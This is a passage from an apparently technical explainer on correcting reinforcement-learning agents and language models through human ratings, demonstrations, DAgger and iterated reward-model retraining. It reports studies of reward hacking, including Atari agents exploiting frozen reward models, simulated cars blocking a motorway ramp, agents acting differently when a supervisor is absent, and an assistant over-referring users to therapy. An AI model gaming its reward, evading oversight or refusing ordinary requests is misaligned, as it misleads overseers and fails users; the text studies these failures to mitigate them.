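The agents that only imitated had much less human help than the agents that beat them. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a rater makes 750 comparisons an hour, so 1,133 comparisons take about an hour and a half and 6,800 take about nine hours. The recorded demonstrations last about 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 for Q*bert, with the other games in between. The researchers didn't test whether another hour and a half of demonstrations would have helped imitation as much as the comparisons did. For agents taught both ways, half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so more demonstrations might have added little.

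Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, by the researchers' estimate. The estimate includes the time the tester spent playing, but not the time the tester had already spent becoming an expert. The contractors who compared clips didn't need that expertise.

Later studies haven't settled which method is quicker. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, with about 10,000 items of each type. No type was best everywhere. Demonstrations did best in a swimming task, while descriptions of good and bad situations generally did best overall. But a program generated all the feedback, and 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far longer than 10,000 comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) measured people's effort. Participants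 who answered comparison questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, whereas a separate group who had guided a robot by hand rated it at 31.7. Each group had only 12 people, and the gap would probably be smaller if the demonstrations were written answers.

### Live and frozen feedback

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with live feedback in any game, even though its reward model was already trained, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

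Live feedback didn't prevent every exploit from starting. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes. But the researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. Under live feedback, an exploit that takes up a noticeable share of play also appears in the clips. Raters then prefer other clips, and the reward model learns from their choices to stop rewarding the exploit. Nobody has to work out what the agent is doing or write a patch, so the correction takes no human time beyond the comparisons already planned.

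Live correction takes calendar time. When people rather than a program made the comparisons, they did so about every six hours, and the agent took 1.2 million steps in between. An exploit could therefore spread for several hours before anyone could mark it down. The number of comparisons also fell as training went on. If the researchers followed their stated schedule exactly, raters with the full 6,800 comparisons would have judged about 565 pairs in the first six hours of training and 58 in the last six. Those 58 pairs contain 116 clips, so an exploit that filled 1% of play would appear in about one of them. Live correction therefore fixes common errors faster than errors that are rare or appear late in training.

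The games made this easier than elsewhere, because a bad move usually shows on the screen within a second or two. Even so, Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Q*bert confused their raters, and the agent trained on those raters' comparisons failed to get past the first level. In the 2018 experiments, a program with access to the score made most of the comparisons, apparently including those behind the frozen reward models. The evidence that live feedback stops exploits therefore comes mainly from a program whose comparisons were almost always right.

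Human raters taught some agents the wrong goal, and live feedback didn't fix it. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. These agents were meeting the raters' standard, so more comparisons by that standard would only have reinforced the behaviour. Fixing it would have required a different standard, and the new judgments would have competed with the old ones, because Ibarz and colleagues, unlike Christiano and colleagues, kept every comparison in the training data.

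McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found another reason not to treat a live correction as permanent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, they repeated the frozen test with a simulated running robot. When the first agent practised more between batches of comparisons, it ran better, but a new agent trained on the finished reward model did worse. They suggest that the comparisons had come to show mostly good running, which left the reward model with little information about a beginner's clumsy movements. In a simple two-room environment, averaging five reward models removed the failures. If a developer corrects a model through live ratings and later trains a replacement on the same reward model, old errors may return or new ones appear.

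### When freezing is safe

Frozen reward models look better in a recent experiment. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested agents on seven small tasks in which the reward signal has a flaw. In one, a robot arm gets a large bonus for holding down a hidden button. The researchers trained a reward model on experience without the flaw, from either a safe version of the task or random movements that were unlikely to trigger it. They then froze the model and let the agent continue learning in the full task.

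In five of the seven tasks, the frozen reward model worked as well as the true reward. Freezing protected the agent here, because a reward model that kept learning from the flawed signal would have learned to assign value to the button. In the Atari experiments, the live signal came from a mostly reliable judge, so freezing deprived the agent of good information. Whether to freeze depends on whether the old reward model's guess about new behaviour is less wrong than the latest feedback.

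Freezing the reward model failed badly in a task called Absent Supervisor. The shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and the agent is penalised for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present during the safe training but only half the time afterwards. The frozen model gave poor guidance in this unfamiliar situation, and nine of ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. There were signs of hacking in a second task, where a bucket makes all the tomatoes in a garden look watered. One of the ten agents controlling a four-legged robot also found errors in its frozen reward model. The agent's predicted reward rose far above anything it could have earned, while its true performance collapsed.

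*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) comes closer to testing a correction, because it starts with reward formulas that are already wrong. One formula rewards self-driving cars for high average speed, so they block a motorway ramp to keep other vehicles from joining. In each round, a simulated judge compares the current agent's behaviour with that of a reference agent, which in three of the four tasks had learned by imitating human decisions. The method then adds a correction to the formula, mainly where it had given too much reward. After two updates, the method did better than every tested alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. It also needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The imitated behaviour didn't have to be good, but it had to be different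 enough to expose the fault.

The researchers then kept the repaired formulas unchanged and trained for longer. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic task and in one about pandemic restrictions. In the third task, giving insulin to people with diabetes, performance eventually got worse, much as it did for the counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained against a fixed reward model.

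## Correcting a learner on its own mistakes

Unlike the recorded demonstrations, the ratings in the Atari experiments covered the agent's latest mistakes. Demonstrations can cover them too if the demonstrator watches the learner act and shows what it should have done in the situations it reached. Robotics researchers have used this method for over a decade, and developers of software agents have recently adopted it.

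### How small errors grow

Suppose a program learns to steer a racing kart from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain almost nothing about what to do at the edge. The program copies the steering imperfectly, drifts to one side, and sees a picture unlike those it learned from. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further out. The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes the same problem in robots in *π∗0.6* (2025). A gripper lands slightly off target, the scene no longer matches the training data, and the next mistake is bigger. The company considers this less of a problem for language models that give a single answer. But a model that uses tools over dozens of turns is more like the kart, because each command changes what it sees next.

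Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let a run have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the rate at which the policy departs from the demonstrator's action in situations that the demonstrator visits. Then

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

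With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra loss is at most 10, a tenth of the largest possible loss. The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can spoil every step after it. Over 100 steps, this policy has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake. If a mistake ruins the rest of the run, it wastes about half the steps on average, so the expected loss is about 5 steps, half the bound. If mistakes did no lasting harm, the expected loss would be only 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40.

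More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in the game Super Tux Kart on more and more laps by a human driver, but it kept falling off the track just as often because most of the laps were very similar. In Super Mario Bros., the trained program often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator always jumped from further back, so no recording showed how to get free. Adding good demonstrations to outweigh the bad behaviour, as in the chatbot example, would not have helped, because the good demonstrations never included the situations in which the program went wrong.

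### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the developers record each situation it reaches.
3. For each of those situations, the demonstrator says what the right action would have been.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier examples and train a new policy on the whole pool.
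5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled moments. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. At five steering decisions a second, fifteen laps take about 50 minutes to drive. The same amount of ordinary demonstration had brought no improvement, so the gain came from labelling better situations rather than from extra human time.

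For Mario, the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It labelled 5,000 situations in each of 20 rounds, which few people would be willing to do. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the trained policy covered 2,980 units on average. This rose slightly to 3,030 when the planning program also controlled Mario part of the time, mostly in the early rounds. Without that help, much of the early data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

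DAgger's loop helps less when one output hardly affects the next situation. In a test on reading handwritten words, the program used its guess at each letter to help read the next. It got 83.6% of letters right with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger.

The guarantee for DAgger has the form

$$J(\text{DAgger}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + uT\varepsilon + O(1)$$

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The last term is a remainder that doesn't grow with T. With the same numbers as before, the leading term is 0.1u. If u is at most 2, the leading term is at most 0.2, instead of 10. But u can be as large as T. A driver can steer back from the edge of the track, whereas a software agent that has deleted the only copy of a file may have ruined the rest of the job. In that case u is about 100, and the leading term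 is about 10 again.

This comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because ε in the first formula is the error rate in the demonstrator's orderly situations. In the second, it is the error rate in the messier situations the learner gets into, where a low rate is harder to achieve. The theorem also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, so at least on the order of 100 rounds in this example, though the kart needed far fewer.

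DAgger doesn't correct the demonstrator's mistakes, so if the demonstrator has a bad habit, the learner is taught that habit in more situations. If the demonstrator later improves, the old answers remain in the training data, but a better demonstrator could relabel the recorded situations without running the learner again. In the kart game, that would mean relabeling about 15,000 moments.

### Does plain copying have to scale badly?

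The T² in the first formula was long an argument for interactive correction. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the T² isn't inherent in copying. They start from the number of complete demonstrations, n, instead of a given error rate. Under the older analysis, a learner choosing among |Π| possible policies can fall short of the demonstrator by up to roughly T² log|Π|/n. They prove that the usual training objective, minimising the average of −log π(y|x), can reduce this to T log|Π|/n.

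With log|Π| = 10 and 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, and ignoring constants, the old formula allows a shortfall of 100, which is total failure, while the new one allows 1. DAgger's formula, uT log|Π|/n, also gives 1 if u is 1. The improvement comes from treating each demonstration as a whole. The sum of −log π over all the steps is the negative log probability of the entire sequence of actions, so training on it limits the chance that the policy leaves the demonstrator's path at any point, and leaving the path adds at most T to the shortfall.

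The researchers ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they scaled the rewards to account for task length, longer tasks did not make the copy worse relative to the demonstrator. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can beat plain copying with this objective.

The result holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and applies the same rule at every step, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the T² can return, although it disappears again under a condition similar to a small u. The kart program computed its steering as a weighted sum of colour values in a shrunken image, so it probably couldn't represent a human driver's policy, which may be why extra laps didn't help. A small language model copying a large one, whose answers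 vary from one attempt to the next, probably doesn't meet the conditions either. Foster and colleagues think that interactive correction is likely to help in practice, but that the theory's assumptions are too coarse to explain when. Interactive correction therefore has to be tested on each kind of system.

### Software agents in 2026

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried the loop on agents that repair software. The learners, or *students*, were two open Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the *teacher* was a related coding model with 30 billion. Each task consists of a real bug report, the project's code and tests that a successful repair must pass. The agent has up to 100 turns to search files, edit code and run commands. The researchers trained the students on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym and kept another 100 for testing.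 Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 such tasks, of which 466 worked in their set-up.

Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks. At every turn, a random draw determined whether the teacher's or the student's action was carried out, but the teacher always supplied the action for the student to copy. The teacher took every turn in the first round, so that round was ordinary demonstration. It took 80% of turns in the second round and 60% in the last three, so the student never controlled more than about 40%.

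Li and colleagues compared this with four other ways of training the same students:

- With *fixed demonstrations*, the student copied 684 successful repairs that the teacher had made alone.
- With *on-policy distillation*, the student worked alone, and the teacher scored every word fragment it wrote by how probable the teacher found that fragment. The student still learns to resemble the teacher, but from scores on its own output, so the method lies between demonstrations and ratings. It requires the teacher's probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't reveal.
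- With *teacher completion*, the student took up to the first 40 turns, and the teacher finished the job. The student learned the teacher's actions for all the turns, including those it had taken itself.
- With *reinforcement learning*, the student made eight attempts at each task, and the tests served as the grader.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each student solved.

| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench |
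|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Fixed demonstrations | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Teacher completion | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

On SWE-bench, the 4B student trained with DAgger solved about 20 more of the 466 tasks than the one trained on fixed demonstrations, and 18 more than the one trained by on-policy distillation. On the SWE-Gym test, it beat the distillation student by only one task. Luck could explain part of these gaps, although the methods ranked in the same order on SWE-bench for both students. Most of the improvement over the untrained 4B model came from fixed demonstrations, which taught it to submit a repair more often, raising its submission rate from 52% of tasks to 98%.

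The researchers also compared the methods after equal amounts of training data, using the 4B student and 100 of the SWE-bench tasks. DAgger improved faster than on-policy distillation at first, reaching 20% with about 3,000 training samples, compared with 13% for distillation. With more data, DAgger rose to 26%, while fixed demonstrations peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%.

Li and colleagues also found more direct evidence of drift by measuring the KL divergence between student and teacher in situations the student had reached by itself. Under fixed demonstrations, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, so more training on the teacher's own path had made the student less like the teacher in these situations. Under DAgger, it stayed at about 0.10.

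Reinforcement learning did very badly, but this was not a fair test of ratings against demonstrations. It used only 293 tasks, so Li and colleagues left it out of the equal-data comparison. It also had no help from a stronger model and started from the untrained student, whereas developers usually start reinforcement learning after demonstration training.

The experiment needed no human labelling because the teacher was a model, but the teacher had to answer at every turn. If a software engineer had labelled the 2,560 attempts instead, the work would have taken about 1,280 hours, assuming, for illustration, 30 turns per attempt and one minute per turn. DAgger would therefore be an expensive way to correct a software agent without a strong model to act as the teacher.

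### Correcting less of each attempt

The expert can instead step in only once. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model begins a software task, and an expert model takes over at a random turn and finishes it. The student then trains on a single continuous record, which takes less computation than handling a separate correction for each turn. The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee because, after the takeover, the record contains the situations the expert reached rather than those the student would have reached.

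In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) limit the teacher to correcting single steps. After initial training on a small set of demonstrations, the student attempts a whole task. The teacher replaces only the first wrong step, and the student continues from there. If it goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times. The corrected attempt becomes a demonstration only if the student then succeeds. Yang and colleagues' annotation tool does much the same with single words.

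Lyu and colleagues then apply reinforcement learning, starting the student just before its original error instead of at the beginning of the task. The student gets a large reward for finishing the task correctly, and smaller ones for reproducing the teacher's fix or at least avoiding the old mistake in the proper format. On 12 benchmarks, a student with 7 billion parameters came close to its 72-billion-parameter teacher and did much better than students trained only by copying or only by reinforcement learning. The correction serves first as a demonstration and then marks where to apply the ratings.

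### Teachers who can't help

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the demonstrator knows what to do wherever the learner ends up. This is reasonable for a person watching a kart near the edge of a track, but less so for a language model that has to continue someone else's faulty reasoning. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that being able to solve a problem from scratch doesn't guarantee being able to recover from a bad start.

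On-policy distillation is especially vulnerable to this problem because the teacher scores the student's solution instead of writing its own. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), students that had already made an error moved closer to the teacher's probabilities but became no more accurate than before training. The same procedure did improve a weaker student on an easier benchmark, so the problem seems to depend on how often the student is still on the right track when the teacher scores its work. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple navigation task where the teacher and student initially head for different targets. When their directions differed by 45 degrees or less, the student learned to reach the teacher's target. At 60 degrees or more, the student's later steps more often took it to places where the teacher's feedback was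 unreliable.

A more capable teacher doesn't always teach better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) paired one small student with four teachers, and the student learned least from the teacher that performed best on its own. The paper attributes this to whether a teacher's scores distinguish the student's correct attempts from its wrong ones, which developers could check on a sample before training. The right teacher may also change during training. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) warns that a student may overtake a fixed teacher on some problems, and that the teacher's preferences can then spoil solutions that were already correct. The old limit on copying then returns for those problems. Lyu and colleagues keep a correction only if the task succeeds, which offers some protection, although a poor correction can pass if the student recovers from it.

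Even accurate corrections sometimes fail to improve a model. Chandok and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, trained models to label scientific images by clicking through a graphical interface. Models trained only to copy demonstrations had 0% accuracy on two of nine tasks, both involving tracking animals through a video. The researchers then collected 50 attempts per task in which the model chose 90% of the actions and a program that knew the answers chose the rest. The program also supplied the right action at each step. After retraining on these corrections and the original data, accuracy was still 0%. In all 60 test runs, the model used up its 500 steps without placing any markers.

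Chandok and Park conclude that the tasks were too difficult and that compounding errors were not the problem. They may be right, but they appear to have run only one round, with few attempts. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed one of the tasks 53% of the time when given a written description of the current state. A learner that never places a marker also rarely reaches the later stages, where the demonstrator could teach it what comes next. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues had the teacher take at least 60% of the turns, compared with 10% in Chandok and Park's experiment.

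### Taking over from a robot

People find it hard to correct a moving machine. In DAgger, control may alternate between the person and the policy from one moment to the next, and Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, explain that this makes a robot oscillate and respond in ways the person doesn't expect. A robot arm in motion often can't wait while someone thinks about its last command, as a software agent can.

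Many robotics teams therefore use a variant called HG-DAgger, for "human-gated". The person watches, takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe situation, and hands control back when it is safe again. The corrections are better, but during a long takeover the person may steer the robot far from where it would have gone by itself, so the data cover fewer of its own mistakes. Devices that let the person feel the robot's movements reduce this problem but require more labour. Wang and Kantor instead estimate the policy's typical errors from recorded takeovers and generate extra examples of recovering from them. In simulation, this worked as well as the best of several hand-chosen amounts of random variation, but a program stood in for the human expert.

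Physical Intelligence combines takeovers with reinforcement learning in a method called Recap, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, the technical paper, describe in detail. The policy starts with training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, and then on demonstrations of the particular job, such as making espresso. After that, the robot practises:

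1. The robot attempts the job, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second model, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. If the prediction improves after an action by more than a set threshold, the system labels the action good, and otherwise bad.
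3. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with these labels attached. In use, it receives the "good" label and produces the kind of action that goes with it.

Every human correction automatically gets the "good" label. Amin and colleagues note that this is reasonable if the experts always correct well, so the policy would learn an expert's mistakes much as it does from ordinary demonstrations. In each round, the developers retrain from the original general-purpose model rather than the latest version, because they found that this stops the policy from drifting. They report that even one round often brings a large improvement.

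On the hardest jobs, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with demonstration training alone. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without interruption, and Physical Intelligence reports a success rate of over 90% for each stage of the job. The final system learned from both takeovers and its own practice, so these results don't measure how much each contributed.

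Amin and colleagues didn't expect takeovers to be enough. Interrupting a robot is disruptive, even experts don't correct consistently, and a takeover does little for subtle qualities such as speed. People may also step in too late. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle, the problem appears only when it tries to insert the holder. An expert who takes over then shows it how to insert the holder but not how to grasp it. The value function can rate the earlier grasp poorly if its predictions are good enough. Physical Intelligence therefore uses corrections mainly for large, obvious mistakes and relies on practice with rewards for finer ones. However, this practice can require a lot of data. Physical Intelligence (March 2026) described Recap as aimed at broad improvement with large-scale data collection, and introduced a separate reinforcement-learning method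 for precise steps such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

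## Retraining the reward model round after round

DAgger collects new demonstrations in situations the latest policy gets into. Language-model developers do something similar with ratings in iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, where each round begins with new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs. Raters can mark down an exploit of the reward model once it becomes common in these outputs, but it is less clear whether the errors stop after a few rounds or the policy learns a new exploit each time.

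### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used iterated training on a chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one check, they split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against only one of them. Both models gave the policies similar scores early in training, but later the model that wasn't used for training scored them lower than the other did.

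The researchers suspected that the comparisons contained too few very good answers. They had crowdworkers compare answers from the best policy so far, mixed these comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. According to the paper's abstract, they repeated this cycle weekly.

A controlled test compared two reward models trained on the same amount of data. One was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other was trained on about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from models that chose the best of several answers, and 15,000 from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model, so comparing newer outputs helped even without extra data. But judging became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early answers and 67% of those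 between the latest ones.

Some of the ratings also taught the assistant what to avoid without showing it what to do instead. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers. Many early versions of the assistant responded to any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved this. The researchers hoped to have raters choose the best answer in future.

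Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model. Before each new version, the developers collected comparisons of the latest models' outputs. Comparisons arrived in weekly batches and eventually numbered more than a million.

Meta began with demonstrations but stopped after collecting 27,540. When the developers examined 180 of them, they found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', and concluded that they could put more effort into comparisons. More demonstrations from the same people would probably have corrected few of the model's errors.

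Repeated training also introduced an error. The third version learned only from the best-scoring answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Later versions also learned from the best answers of all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated rater instead. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labels pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from the labels. A policy trains against one of the smaller models, and the gold model scores the policy's answers. The gold model's scores define true quality in this setup,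 so the researchers can track it at every stage.

As training continued, the policies overoptimised. For a single round of reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the improvement in the gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. A larger α means quality improves more with distance, and a larger β means the reward model becomes misleading sooner. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

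To extend the formula to k rounds, they suppose that the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round and that fresh feedback produces a new reward model in between. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives an improvement of 3.1, two give 5.2, four give 7.3 and eight give 9.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 2.1. With weekly rounds, going from four to eight takes four more weeks.

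With a single round, the gold score peaks at a distance of about d = 10.3, so there is no point in going much further. By d = 28, the policy is no better than when it started.

The doubling rule applies only when the total distance is fixed. If each of four rounds could go as far as the first, the total distance would be 40 and the improvement 12.4, four times that of one round. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and they left experiments with several rounds to others.

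### Errors that extra rounds leave behind

In the formula, the number of rounds appears only in the term with β, so retraining does not correct the errors reflected in α. The researchers attribute β mainly to outputs unlike those in the comparisons. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the raters' comparisons. The reward model learns to favour length, and the policy starts writing answers far longer than any the raters saw, even though the extra length no longer helps. Retraining on comparisons of these new answers can correct the reward model.

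The errors behind α occur even on familiar outputs. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, and quality and error vary equally, then on average only half of any increase in the score reflects better quality. A policy trained for high scores is therefore partly trained for errors that raise the score, and a new reward model has new errors. Misleading correlations have a similar effect. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may reward length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In these experiments, larger reward models had a lower β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

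Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A small batch of corrective comparisons may therefore achieve little unless the developer adds it to a large existing set.

The simulation excludes rater mistakes because the gold model's ratings are correct by definition. Extra rounds of retraining don't correct these mistakes, such as raters believing the robot hand was holding an object when it only appeared to be.

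Developers can reduce the problem of unfamiliar outputs without collecting new ratings. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model in stages, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs. Their policy reached a higher final reward than ordinary training did with the same data. However, reweighting can't help much with an exploit that appears nowhere in the old comparisons.

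### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues had left open. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the reward models 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model picked the better answer. The researchers repeated nearly every setting eight times with different random seeds, and one setting four times. They varied three parts of the procedure:

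| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for fitting the reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling did best, and the other two also beat a single round |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model; average score of all models so far; lowest score; one model with averaged parameters | Small differences, but larger reward models made combined scores more useful |
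| Starting point of the policy | Original fine-tuned model; latest policy; a point in between | The original model was the most reliable |

After one round, policies with a KL divergence from the original above about 200 scored lower than the original on the gold model. After four rounds, with comparisons pooled across rounds and the policy reset each time, the gold score stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

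Pooling increased the data from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, which explains part of its advantage. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. As in Anthropic's test, newer outputs were more informative than the same number of older ones.

The flattening looks roughly like what the formula gives. With the invented values above, the formula's gains are 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9 for the second, third and fourth rounds. The comparison is loose because the formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, while the best runs here went back to the start.

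Four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, or just under nine hours a round. If people had made the comparisons at 2.3 minutes each, the rate in the book-summary study, each round would have taken 38 hours of their time.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the worst choice was to retrain the reward model and let the current policy continue training. The continuing policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When the researchers sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted the policy each round, it improved in every round. They attribute the failure to the continuing policy's much narrower range of outputs after long training.

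Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy sometimes gives. Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example is trained with a perfect new judge that scores careful answers 2 points above the rest. If 70% of its answers are careful at the start, training raises their share to 95%. If earlier rounds had already reduced that share to 0.1%, and the KL penalty is measured from the spoiled policy, the same judge raises it to only 0.7%. Getting back above 70% would take four rounds, even if training found the best achievable policy every time. In practice, only about one answer in a thousand would be careful at first, so there would be few careful answers to reward.

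A restart removes the bad habit, so developers don't have to train it away, and the comparisons that exposed it stay in the data. Bai and colleagues restarted their chat assistant in each round. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) did the same in two rounds with agents that build towers in a virtual world, and Physical Intelligence now does so with robots. But a restart also discards good behaviour, which the policy has to learn again. A developer who corrects ratings therefore avoids writing new answers but may still need a full training run.

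Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous starting point and the latest policy. This policy improved steadily on average but did not match the restarted one, and the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover. The method worked better with the larger reward model, perhaps because the policy had overoptimised less against that model to begin with. Developers who want to keep some of their progress should probably stop training early, before overoptimisation starts.

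### Updating the judge during training

If short rounds are better than long ones, developers could update the reward model almost continuously, as the Atari experiments did with live feedback. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared periodic and continuous updates. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter language model, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters. In the periodic version, the researchers retrained everything from the initial models after every 25,600 comparisons. Shorter periods gave better results, but restarting so often became impractical. The continuous version adjusted the reward model and then the policy after every 64 comparisons.

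The performance of earlier continuous methods collapsed after a certain number of updates. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. Without it, training pushes one answer in a pair down exactly as hard as it pushes the other up. They also penalized the policy for moving away from a running average of recent policies rather than from the original policy.

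The full method, which also chose pairs that the reward model was unsure about, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match single-round training on 200,000, which would greatly reduce the hours of human rating. However, the policy was learning general preferences rather than recovering from a fault, and the simulator that supplied the comparisons also judged the results. Outside language models, *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a reward model on a video generator's current outputs.

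Baldo and colleagues, whose counselling model hacked even a retrained reward model, proposed leaving the reward model alone and correcting its scores during training. Their system works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and their scores, looking for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage.
2. It can add one new penalty to a list, with a description of the habit.
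3. A smaller model checks every output against the whole list and subtracts 0.5 from the score for each penalty that applies.
4. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled outputs trigger it.

In the counselling task, the list accumulated 20 penalties over 200 steps. Baldo and colleagues report an average quality of 3.84 over the last quarter of training, compared with 3.39 for the reward model alone. The uncorrected policy's best score was 3.69. On creative writing, the score was 60.8 instead of 56.0. The penalties still improved quality when the researchers combined them with the retrained reward model.

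These corrections take no human time and happen within the same training run, but they don't stop an exploit from starting. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as fast as before until a penalty explicitly covered them, and the most common habits persisted at low rates. The method also depends on a language model detecting and describing the habit, so it seems better suited to repeated phrases than to problems like subtly bad advice.

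### When the policy shapes its own judge

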